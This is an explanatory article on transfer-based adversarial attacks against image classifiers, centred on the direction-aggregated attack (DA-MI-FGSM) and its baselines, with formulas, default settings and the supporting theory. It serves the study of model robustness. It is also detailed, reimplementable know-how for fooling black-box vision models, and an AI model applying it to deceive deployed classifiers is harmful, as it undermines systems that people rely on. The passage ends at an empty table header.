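# Direction-aggregated adversarial attacks: averaging gradient directions so that adversarial examples transfer between models

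## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and why strong attacks often fail to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration is a faint pattern added to a photograph. A person still recognises the object in the photograph, but the classifier outputs a different label, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered image.

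An attacker who cannot inspect the model they want to fool can exploit that shared weakness by building the example on another model, one they own or have downloaded, and then trying it on the target. Quite often the example fails there. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) proposes one remedy, which is to sum the signs of the gradients at many noisy copies of the image.

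### The attacker's problem

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$ with true label $y$ and computes a probability for every class. The image is a list of pixel values between 0 and 255. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size in these studies, has 268,203 of these values. The loss $L(x, y)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that $f$ assigns to $y$, so it is near zero when the classifier is confident and correct.

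Training adjusts a classifier's internal weights to lower the loss over many images, while an attacker keeps those weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, which has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss increases as that value goes up. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes all the entries together.

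With no limit on the changes, the attacker could simply swap the photograph for a different one. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ rules this out by capping the change to any single pixel value. The problem is then

$$\max_{x^*} L(x^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $x^*$ is the adversarial example and the norm picks out the largest change to any pixel value. Most of the studies here use $\epsilon = 16$, about 6% of the range.

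In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its gradients. In the transfer setting, the attacker computes gradients only on a surrogate model and submits the finished image to a separate target model (some papers call it the "victim" model). Transfer attacks are a kind of black-box attack, meaning that the attacker has no access to the target's gradients. Other black-box attacks send the target many trial images and learn from its outputs, which transfer attacks don't need to do.

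The yardstick in both settings is the attack success rate, the percentage of $M$ adversarial images that a model misclassifies:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^*) \neq y_i\right].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the model gives any wrong label and 0 otherwise. Classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary photographs, so experimenters start from images that the models label correctly. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 such images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

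### One step, many steps, momentum

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at the simplest attack by thinking about linear models. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the sum by $w^\top \eta$, and if no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average size $m$, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. Each change is tiny, but $n$ is in the hundreds of thousands. Their hypothesis was that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the gradient standing in for the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

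$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right).$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into $+1$ or $-1$ (or 0, if the entry is exactly zero), and the result is the attack direction. Because this discards magnitudes, a pixel that barely affects the loss changes by the same amount as one that affects it strongly.

Networks are only roughly linear, though, and the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss 16 units away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced an iterative version, I-FGSM, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It takes $T$ small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

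$$x_{t+1}^* = \operatorname{Clip}_x^{\epsilon}\left\{x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t^*, y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x_0^* = x.$$

Clipping keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The step size is often set to $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, so a budget of $\epsilon = 16$ over $T = 10$ steps gives a step size of 1.6.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running sum of earlier gradients. Their attack, MI-FGSM, replaces the update with

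$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t^*, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t^*, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \operatorname{Clip}_x^{\epsilon}\left\{x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\},$$

with $g_0 = 0$. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past carries over. Dividing by the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values, puts the gradients on a common scale, since their size varies from one iteration to the next. Transfer peaked at around $\mu = 1$, where the attack simply adds up all the normalised gradients so far. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives back I-FGSM, and a single iteration gives back FGSM.

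### The stronger attack transfers worse

I-FGSM solves the attacker's problem much better than FGSM does, but its images can be less effective against other models. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) ran both attacks on the network Inception-v3 and tested the images on other networks. I-FGSM had a higher success rate than FGSM on Inception-v3 itself (99.9% versus 67.1%) but a lower one on the related network Inception-v4 (20.7% versus 26.7%).

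| Attack success rate (%), surrogate Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| PGD | 99.5 | 17.3 | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| C&W | 100.0 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 14.3 |

PGD (projected gradient descent) is I-FGSM started from a random point. C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is an optimisation attack that also tries to keep the perturbation small. Both almost always fool the surrogate, but they fool other models less often than FGSM does.

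A gap of six points on 1,000 images is about three standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other groups have found the same thing. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, used 5,000 images and a budget of 15, and got a wider gap on Inception-v4, with 23.5% for FGSM against 14.8% for I-FGSM. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already concluded from similar results that single-step attacks were the best choice when the attacker cannot see the target. In a recent benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, which used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM reached 99.6% on the surrogate and 36.5% on the older network VGG-16, while FGSM reached 49.2%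 and 54.6%. FGSM did better on VGG-16 than on the surrogate used to compute the attack, which suggests that some targets are just easier to fool.

There are exceptions. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, I-FGSM examples built on Inception-v4 fooled Inception-v3 slightly more often than FGSM examples did (35.8% against 32.7%). The same happened when Inception-ResNet-v2 was the surrogate.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

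This problem is usually called overfitting. A model overfits when it does very well on its training data but poorly on new data, because it has learned accidents of the training set along with the general pattern. Dong and colleagues suggested that building an adversarial example is a similar process, and Lin and colleagues made the analogy explicit. The image corresponds to the trained parameters, since the optimiser adjusts its pixel values. The surrogate corresponds to the training set, the target models to the test set, and transfer to generalisation. On this reading, attacking a single surrogate is like training on a single data point, which a powerful optimiser would be expected to overfit.

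Dong and colleagues argue that different networks learn similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image. Each network has small regions where its output is wrong for reasons specific to that network. I-FGSM greedily increases the surrogate's loss and easily ends up in such a region, at a local maximum that other networks lack. FGSM takes one crude step and underfits. It fails on many images even against the surrogate, but the adversarial examples it does find are less specific to that network.

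In one experiment, success on the target models gradually declined as the number of I-FGSM iterations increased from 1 to 10, much as test accuracy can decline when training goes on too long. A second experiment enlarges the "training set", which I think makes it more telling.

They attacked three networks at once by combining their outputs, then tested on a fourth, held-out network. With Inception-v3 held out, I-FGSM now succeeded on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%. I-FGSM also did better when each of the other three networks was held out. With more surrogates to fit, the better optimiser produces examples that transfer better, as expected from the analogy.

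Perturbation size could explain part of the original gap between FGSM and I-FGSM. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full 16, whereas I-FGSM with ten steps of 1.6 moves a pixel value that far only if all ten steps go in the same direction. FGSM perturbations are therefore larger overall, and larger perturbations transfer better. Dong and colleagues mention size as a possible reason for the success of momentum, which makes successive steps agree more often. Size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because I-FGSM's steps also cancel when it attacks three networks, yet it still beats FGSM there.

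Later work ties the overfitting to curvature. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) compares a multi-step attack with a single step of the same total length. The multi-step perturbation leans more towards the top eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves upwards most sharply. Intuitively, each small step along such a direction makes the slope steeper, so the next step leans further the same way. If another network's loss curves differently, that part of the perturbation doesn't help against it.

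Momentum considerably improves transfer. In the original experiments, it raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and did not lower success on Inception-v3 itself. For the same attack and pair of networks, Wang and He (2021) measured 43.6% in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, and Huang and colleagues list 40.0%. Differences of a few points between separate papers deserve little weight.

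### Attacks that transform the image

If one surrogate is too small a training set for an adversarial example, the attacker can try to augment it, much as data augmentation adds resized or cropped copies of each image when training a model. Lin and colleagues call this model augmentation. If a transformation hardly changes the loss, applying it to the image before the surrogate acts like using a slightly different surrogate. Three attacks built on this idea serve as baselines for the direction-aggregated attack.

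The diverse inputs method (DIM), from Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. It does this with probability 0.5 at each iteration and otherwise leaves the image unchanged. With momentum added, it raised the attack success rate on Inception-v4 from 36.6% to 63.9% in their tests.

SI-NI-FGSM, from Lin and colleagues, averages the gradients over five copies of the image with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. It also uses Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at $x_t^* + \alpha \mu g_t$, a point further along the accumulated direction, instead of at the current image. Its success rate on Inception-v4 was 76.0%, and each iteration requires five gradient computations.

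The translation-invariant method (TIM) has a different target in view: models with defences, among them adversarially trained models. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, clean images, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, observed that defended models rely on different regions of the image from ordinary ones, and they sought perturbations that still work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Averaging over all shifts of up to $k$ pixels each way would take $(2k+1)^2$ gradients, or 49 for $k = 3$. But if a small shift barely changes the gradient, the average is approximately a weighted sum of shifted copies of one gradient, which amounts to smoothing that gradient with a kernel $W$:

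$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right) = W * \nabla_x L(x, y).$$

Here $T_{-i,-j}$ undoes a shift of $i$ and $j$ pixels, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that shift. One gradient per iteration is enough.

These attacks alter different parts of the update, so researchers often combine them, and names such as TI-DIM and SI-NI-TI-DIM list the components. The benefit depends on the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input transformations, especially resizing, can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model.

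## How the direction-aggregated attack computes its step

The direction-aggregated attack (DA attack) adds random noise to the image before computing a gradient, whereas DIM resizes the image and SI-NI-FGSM darkens it. Huang and colleagues argue that a surrogate's decision boundary bends sharply around a given image, so the attack direction at that exact point can suit only the surrogate. They compute the attack direction at many nearby points and take the majority direction for each pixel. Their main version, DA-MI-FGSM, does this inside the momentum attack MI-FGSM.

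### One iteration, line by line

The attack starts at the clean image, $x_0^* = x$, with an empty running sum, $g_0 = 0$. Each of its $T$ iterations begins by making $N$ noisy copies of the current image. The noise $\xi_i$ for copy $i$ comes from the Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$, so each pixel value gets its own random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker draws fresh noise for every copy in every iteration and uses it only to choose the points at which to compute gradients. The noise isn't added to the adversarial example, so it doesn't count toward the perturbation budget.

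At each copy, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, replaces every entry with its sign, and adds the result to a total:

$$a_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t^* + \xi_i, y)\right).$$

This total is the aggregated direction. Each entry is the number of copies at which the loss rises with that pixel value, minus the number at which it falls. With $N = 30$, an entry of 20 means that the loss rises at 25 of the copies and falls at the other 5.

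The remaining two lines are those of MI-FGSM, with $a_t$ in place of the gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{a_t}{\|a_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \operatorname{Clip}_x^{\epsilon}\left\{x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}.$$

Dividing by the $L_1$ norm prevents an iteration in which the copies agreed almost everywhere from counting more in the running sum than one in which they mostly disagreed. Within an iteration, pixels on which more copies agree still get more weight.

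The last line moves each pixel value up or down by $\alpha$ and clips the result, as in I-FGSM. If $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, the steps add up to at most $\epsilon$, so the budget clip changes nothing. With larger steps, the total can exceed the budget. For example, the released code for DIM, *attack.py*, takes 20 steps of one grey level (one unit on the 0 to 255 scale) under a budget of 16, so a pixel value that always moved in the same direction would exceed the budget without the clip. The code also clips pixel values to the valid brightness range.

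DA-MI-FGSM applies the sign function twice. The outer sign, in the last line, comes from FGSM. The inner sign, inside the sum, discards the size of each copy's gradient before the gradients are combined. An older attack also averages over noise but lacks this inner sign.

### Default settings and the scale of the noise

The defaults are $N = 30$ copies, $\sigma = 0.05$, $\epsilon = 16$, $T = 12$ iterations and $\mu = 1$. The step size is $\epsilon/T = 16/12$, or about 1.33 grey levels.

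The paper does not state the pixel scale for $\sigma$. It can hardly be the 0 to 255 scale used for the budget, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 grey levels would leave the 30 copies practically identical. A standard deviation of 0.05 equals 12.75 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 6.4 if they run from −1 to 1. The DIM code converts images to the range from −1 to 1 because its Inception network requires inputs in that range. Huang and colleagues attack the same family of networks, so 6.4 is more likely.

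The difference matters to anyone reimplementing the attack, because with a standard deviation of 12.75 grey levels, about one noise value in five exceeds the budget of 16 in magnitude, compared with about one in eighty at 6.4.

Huang and colleagues also tried uniform noise between −0.08 and 0.08. Its standard deviation is $0.08/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.046, so it spreads the copies almost as widely as the default Gaussian noise does.

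### Averaging before or after taking the sign

Huang and colleagues first posted their attack in April 2021. Three years earlier, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had already proposed computing gradients at noisy copies of the image to improve transfer. They borrowed the idea from SmoothGrad, a technique for producing clearer pictures of which pixels matter to a classifier. Their variance-reduced attack averages the raw gradients over $m$ copies and takes the sign only afterwards:

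$$G_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(x_t^* + \xi_i, y), \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \operatorname{Clip}_x^{\epsilon}\left\{x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(G_t)\right\}.$$

For their main ImageNet comparison, Wu and colleagues used $m = 20$ copies, with $\sigma = 15$ on the 0 to 255 scale, and took five steps of size 5 under a budget of 15. Their noise is somewhat stronger than the DA attack's under the wider reading of $\sigma$, and more than twice as strong under the narrower one. The steps add up to 25, so clipping does take effect here, and a pixel value reaches its limit after three steps in the same direction. They also tested a one-step version, vr-FGSM, and a version with momentum.

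Huang and colleagues acknowledge the connection. Without the inner sign, their update uses the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose output is an average over noisy copies of the input, and the attack reduces to gradient averaging. The new element in the basic DA attack is therefore the inner sign. Comparing DA-MI-FGSM with MI-FGSM measures the combined effect of the sampling and the inner sign, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

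The inner sign can change which way a pixel moves. Suppose that five noisy copies have these gradients at one pixel value:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The gradients average to $0.4/5 = 0.08$, so gradient averaging raises the pixel value, but their signs sum to −3, so direction aggregation lowers it. In general, gradient averaging moves the pixel value in the direction of the mean gradient's sign, while direction aggregation moves it in the direction of the median's sign (the median is −0.1 here) whenever the number of copies is odd and none of the gradients is zero.

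To a first approximation, raising the pixel value by one unit increases the loss by 0.9 at copy 1 and decreases it slightly at the other four, while lowering it does the opposite. Raising the value therefore gives the higher average loss on the surrogate over these five copies, but the attacker wants to fool a different network. The majority vote is the better guide if the steep slope at copy 1 is a quirk of the surrogate, but it discards the most useful of the five gradients if the target has the same steep slope. Which case is more common can't be determined from these five gradients.

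The two rules also weight whole copies differently. For the loss used here, the gradient at a copy is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to class $j$ and $z_j$ is the raw score behind that probability. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$. A copy that the surrogate still labels correctly with 99% confidence therefore has a total weight of 0.01, while a copy on which its confidence has dropped to 50% has a weight of 0.5. If the score gradients are of similar size, the second copy counts about fifty times as much in the raw average. Gradient averaging thus leans towards the copies on which the noise has already shaken the surrogate's confidence, whereas the inner sign gives all copies equal weight.

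The momentum version of the attack divides by the $L_1$ norm after averaging. This rescales the whole sum, so the relative weights of the copies stay the same.

### What momentum keeps

DA-MI-FGSM discards the size of the gradients when it takes the inner sign, but it keeps the size of each pixel's majority of plus or minus signs until the last line. The running sum uses the size of that majority as a weight.

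Take an image with only three pixel values, five noisy copies and $\mu = 1$. In the second iteration the vote sums are 5, −3 and 1, meaning that the copies split 5 to 0, 1 to 4 and 3 to 2. Suppose that the vote sums in the first iteration were −3, 1 and −5. The absolute values add up to 9 both times, so the attack divides by 9:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First iteration, vote sum | −3 | 1 | −5 |
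| First iteration, divided by 9 | −0.33 | 0.11 | −0.56 |
| Second iteration, vote sum | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Second iteration, divided by 9 | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.11 |
| Running sum | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.44 |
| Second step | up | down | down |

Pixel 3 moves down in the second step even though the gradients from three of the five current copies point up, because a majority of 1 can't outweigh the unanimous −5 from the first step. Pixel 1 reverses direction because its new majority is larger than its old one. With the default step size, pixels 1 and 2 are back at their original values, and pixel 3 is about 2.67 grey levels darker.

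If the attack had reduced each vote sum to its sign before adding it to the running sum, the contributions would have been $-\frac{1}{3}, \frac{1}{3}, -\frac{1}{3}$ in the first iteration and $\frac{1}{3}, -\frac{1}{3}, \frac{1}{3}$ in the second. These would have cancelled, so no pixel would have moved in the second step.

MI-FGSM also keeps weights in its running sum, but bases them on the size of the gradient. An extremely large gradient at a pixel in one iteration can determine that pixel's direction for the rest of the attack. Vote sums limit this effect because, with 30 copies, their absolute values can only be even numbers from 0 to 30. A pixel gets a large weight when many copies agree on the sign of its gradient, regardless of the gradient's size.

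DA-MI-FGSM therefore aggregates twice. In each iteration, it adds up the gradient signs at points around the current image, and momentum then adds the result to those from earlier iterations. With $\mu = 1$, momentum does not decay the earlier results, so the last of the 12 steps depends on all 360 sign patterns.

Huang and colleagues conjecture that the noisy copies and momentum are "orthogonal", meaning that each improves the attack in its own way. The noisy copies steady each update, and momentum steadies the sequence of updates. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports evidence for momentum's effect. With more iterations, the success rate of I-FGSM falls, while that of MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, levels off.

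The distances give the conjecture some support. A pixel value changes by at most 1.33 grey levels from one iteration to the next, while the noise typically shifts it by 6.4 or 12.75, depending on the scale of $\sigma$, or roughly five or ten times as far. The noisy copies therefore cover a much wider area than two successive images do. Over all 12 iterations, however, a pixel value can change by up to 16 grey levels, so the areas covered by noise and by momentum may well overlap. Both methods also average over nearby images, so "orthogonal" is probably too strong a word.

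More recent attacks have kept this two-level structure. The attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient Guided* (Niu, 2025) also builds on MI-FGSM and samples random points within each iteration. It uses the gradient at the previous sample to choose the direction of the next one and picks only the distance at random, whereas the DA attack draws its samples independently.

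### The variants

The other versions of the attack each change a line or two of DA-MI-FGSM.

DA-FGSM takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the clean image:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x + \xi_i, y)\right)\right).$$

DA-I-FGSM takes $T$ steps without momentum, each along $\operatorname{sign}(a_t)$. In both versions, the outer sign acts directly on the vote sums, so the size of the majority doesn't affect the step. A pixel on which the copies split 16 to 14 moves as far as one on which all 30 agree.

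If the 30 copies split 15 to 15, the vote sum is zero and the votes don't change the pixel value. This would happen about 14% of the time if the gradient's sign at a pixel were a coin toss. In DA-MI-FGSM, the running sum from earlier iterations usually breaks the tie. DA-FGSM has no earlier iterations, so it leaves tied pixels unchanged and can end up with a slightly smaller perturbation than FGSM.

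DA-DIM changes the line that computes the signs. It passes each noisy copy through DIM's random transformation $R$, which acts with probability $p = 0.5$:

$$a_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(R(x_t^* + \xi_i; p), y)\right).$$

In the DIM code, $R$ resizes the image to a random side length of at least 299 pixels and pads it to 330. Backpropagation goes through the resizing, so each gradient still has one entry per original pixel value and the attack can add the signs entry by entry.

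Ordinary DIM draws one transformation per iteration. Read literally, the DA-DIM formula uses a separate draw for every copy, so around 15 of the 30 copies get resized, each differently. On that reading, DA-DIM differs from DIM both in adding noise and in averaging over many more resizings. Separating these effects would require a control attack with 30 randomly resized copies and no noise.

DA-TIM leaves the signs alone and changes the momentum line. It smooths the vote sums with TIM's kernel $W$ before normalising them:

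$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{W * a_t}{\|W * a_t\|_1}.$$

The kernel is a 7 by 7 pixel Gaussian with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7 pixels. Its centre has only about 6% of the total weight, so a pixel's own vote sum matters much less than those of its neighbours combined. If most vote sums in a patch have the same sign, the other pixels in the patch will usually take that sign too. DA-TI-DIM both resizes the noisy copies and smooths the vote sums.

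### What the attack costs

Almost all of the computation goes into gradients, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate. With the default settings, DA-MI-FGSM computes 30 gradients in each of 12 iterations, or 360 per image, compared with 12 for I-FGSM with the same $T$.

| Attack | Gradients per iteration | Iterations | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
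| I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, DIM, TIM | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| DA-FGSM | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| SI-NI-FGSM | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Variance-reduced attack (Wu and colleagues) | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| DA-I-FGSM, DA-MI-FGSM, DA-DIM, DA-TIM, DA-TI-DIM | 30 | 12 | 360 |

The paper's formulas sum from $i = 0$ to $N$, which would give 31 copies and 372 gradients, but the text describes $N$ as the number of samples.

The 30 copies within an iteration don't depend on each other, so a graphics card with enough memory can process them as one batch. Only the 12 iterations have to run in sequence. The running time may grow by much less than a factor of 30, even though the amount of arithmetic grows by about that much. The attacker computes all the gradients on the surrogate, so computing more of them doesn't require any more contact with the target.

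The number of gradients computed per image matters most when comparing attacks. In their main multi-step comparison, Wu and colleagues used 100 gradients per image for both attacks. Plain I-FGSM took 100 small steps, while the variance-reduced attack took five steps with 20 copies each. Huang and colleagues compared their attack, which uses 360 gradients, with baselines that use far fewer. Giving I-FGSM 360 iterations would probably only make it overfit more. But attacks that average over random copies can benefit from additional gradients, so a fair comparison with them has to hold the gradient count fixed.

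## What theory says about averaging gradients over noise

Both ways of combining noisy copies have some theory behind them. Wu and colleagues used a short calculus argument to justify their attack, which averages gradients. The closest results for direction aggregation come from research on training one network across many machines.

### Averaging gradients smooths the loss

Take the average loss over all the noisy copies that an attacker could draw:

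$$L_\sigma(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[L(x + \xi, y)\right].$$

Moving $x$ a little moves every copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

$$\nabla_x L_\sigma(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\nabla_x L(x + \xi, y)\right].$$

An attacker who averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image is therefore increasing the smoothed loss $L_\sigma$ without computing it. Wu and colleagues expected this to improve transfer because the gradients of trained networks vary erratically between nearby images, a phenomenon known as shattered gradients. They hypothesised that this erratic variation is mostly specific to the surrogate.

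A loss with a single input, $L(x) = x + 0.2\sin(20x)$, shows the effect. It is a steady rise with a fast ripple on top. Its slope, $1 + 4\cos(20x)$, swings between −3 and 5. The loss rises overall as $x$ increases, but the slope is negative at about 42% of points, where a gradient attack would step the wrong way.

Gaussian smoothing leaves the straight line alone and multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\exp(-\omega^2\sigma^2/2)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\omega = 20$ the factor is $\exp(-2)$, or about 0.135, so

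$$L_\sigma'(x) = 1 + 4e^{-2}\cos(20x),$$

which stays between about 0.46 and 1.54. Every slope is now positive. Half as much noise isn't enough: with $\sigma = 0.05$ the factor is 0.61, and the slopes still run from −1.4 to 3.4.

### Bias and sampling error

The bias is the difference between the gradient of the smoothed loss and the gradient at the image itself. For small $\sigma$ it grows roughly as $\sigma^2$. Some bias is intended, since the attacker wants to remove the ripple. But the noise also weakens broader features that the surrogate shares with the target. Suppose the loss also contained a wave ten times as long, with $\omega = 2$, and the target had the same wave. Noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ would leave 98% of it, while $\sigma = 1$ would leave 13.5%.

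The attacker also averages over only $N$ copies instead of computing the full expectation. If the gradient at some pixel has a standard deviation of $s$ across copies, the average of $N$ gradients has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the error takes four times as many gradients. In the example, where the ripple falls most steeply, the smoothed slope is 0.46 and $s$ is about 2.8. Thirty copies give a standard error of 0.51, so the average still has the wrong sign about 18% of the time. With 120 copies, that drops to between 3% and 4%.

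The number of pixels doesn't appear in $s/\sqrt{N}$, which is why 30 copies can be useful in a space of 268,203 dimensions. They certainly don't fill the neighbourhood. With noise of 6.4 grey levels per pixel value, practically every copy lies at the same Euclidean distance from the image, about 3,300, and none of them is close to it. (The largest perturbation that the budget of 16 permits has a length of about 8,300.)

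The choice of $\sigma$ is a trade-off between these errors. Huang and colleagues warn that a large $\sigma$ spreads the copies over a wider region, which takes more samples to cover, and that very strong noise may by itself change the surrogate's prediction and disturb the attack direction. In the one-step attack of Wu and colleagues, the best value was about 15 grey levels with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 20 with DenseNet-161, so using a single setting for all surrogates is a compromise.

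### How fast the smoothed gradient can change

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, studied 46 ways of altering images during a transfer attack and proved a bound on the smoothed gradient. Let $C$ be the steepest slope that the loss has anywhere. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the smoothed gradient changes by at most $C\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\,C$, per unit of distance. For general $\sigma$ the bound is

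$$\left\|\nabla L_\sigma(x) - \nabla L_\sigma(x')\right\|_2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|x - x'\|_2.$$

The published theorem has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator, but the integral in its proof gives $\sigma$ there. For $\sigma$ below 1, the published version is true but looser than necessary. For $\sigma$ above 1, it is false, because the loss $C|x|$ violates it at $x = 0$, where the smoothed slope changes at exactly the rate given here.

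In the one-dimensional example, $C$ is 5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, so the bound is about 40. The original slope changes at a rate of up to 80, and the smoothed slope at a rate of up to 11. The bound therefore guarantees that smoothing cuts the maximum rate by about half, but the rate actually falls more than sevenfold.

Yun and colleagues extend the result to other noise with a smooth density. This doesn't cover uniform noise, whose density jumps at the edges, but a direct calculation shows that for uniform noise between $-a$ and $a$, the smoothed gradient changes along any one pixel's axis at a rate of at most $C/a$. Huang and colleagues tried uniform noise with $a = 0.08$ as an alternative. The bound is then $12.5\,C$, close to the $16\,C$ for Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.05$, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either kind of noise.

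The bound applies to an average over infinitely many copies. An average of 30 gradients still has all the kinks of those gradients, only smaller. The bound also doesn't involve a target model. Yun and colleagues argue that steadier gradients reflect fewer of the surrogate's peculiarities, but they offer this as an intuition supported by experiments.

### The vote at each pixel

Direction aggregation sums the signs of the gradients instead of averaging the gradients, so it needs a separate analysis. For a given pixel value, let $p$ be the probability that the gradient there is positive at a randomly drawn copy. The expected sum of signs over $N$ copies is $N(2p - 1)$. As $N$ grows, the sign of the sum settles on whichever sign is more probable, regardless of the gradients' sizes. Replacing one copy's gradient can change the sum by at most 2, whereas a single large enough gradient can determine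 the sign of an average.

*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studies the same rule as a way to train networks. Several machines each compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's weights, using different batches of data. They send only the gradient's signs to a central server, which moves each weight in the direction opposite to the majority sign.

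The analysis assumes that each machine's gradient is an independent, unbiased estimate of the true gradient, with bounded variance. It also assumes that the noise in each entry has a single peak and is symmetric about its mean. Let $S$ be the size of the true entry divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong sign}] \le \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{9S^2} & \text{if } S > \dfrac{2}{\sqrt{3}}, \\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{2} - \dfrac{S}{2\sqrt{3}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

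Even when the noise is much larger than the gradient, each machine's vote is more likely to be right than wrong, so adding votes helps. With $M$ machines, the noise term in the convergence bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$, as it does with averaging.

The guarantee still holds if fewer than half of the machines multiply their gradients by arbitrary numbers, as long as they choose the numbers before seeing the gradients. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 kept learning on ImageNet while three of seven machines sent inverted signs. A noisy copy with an enormous gradient resembles a machine that multiplies its gradient by a large positive number, which doesn't change its votes.

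For the attack, the relevant number is how often the vote recovers the more probable sign. Take 31 votes, the count in the attack's printed algorithm, each right with probability 0.6. Because the attacker draws the noise for each copy separately, the votes at one pixel are independent, and

$$\Pr[\text{majority right}] = \sum_{k=16}^{31}\binom{31}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{31-k} \approx 0.87.$$

| Probability that one vote is right | Majority of 31 right | Majority of 101 right |
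|---|---|---|
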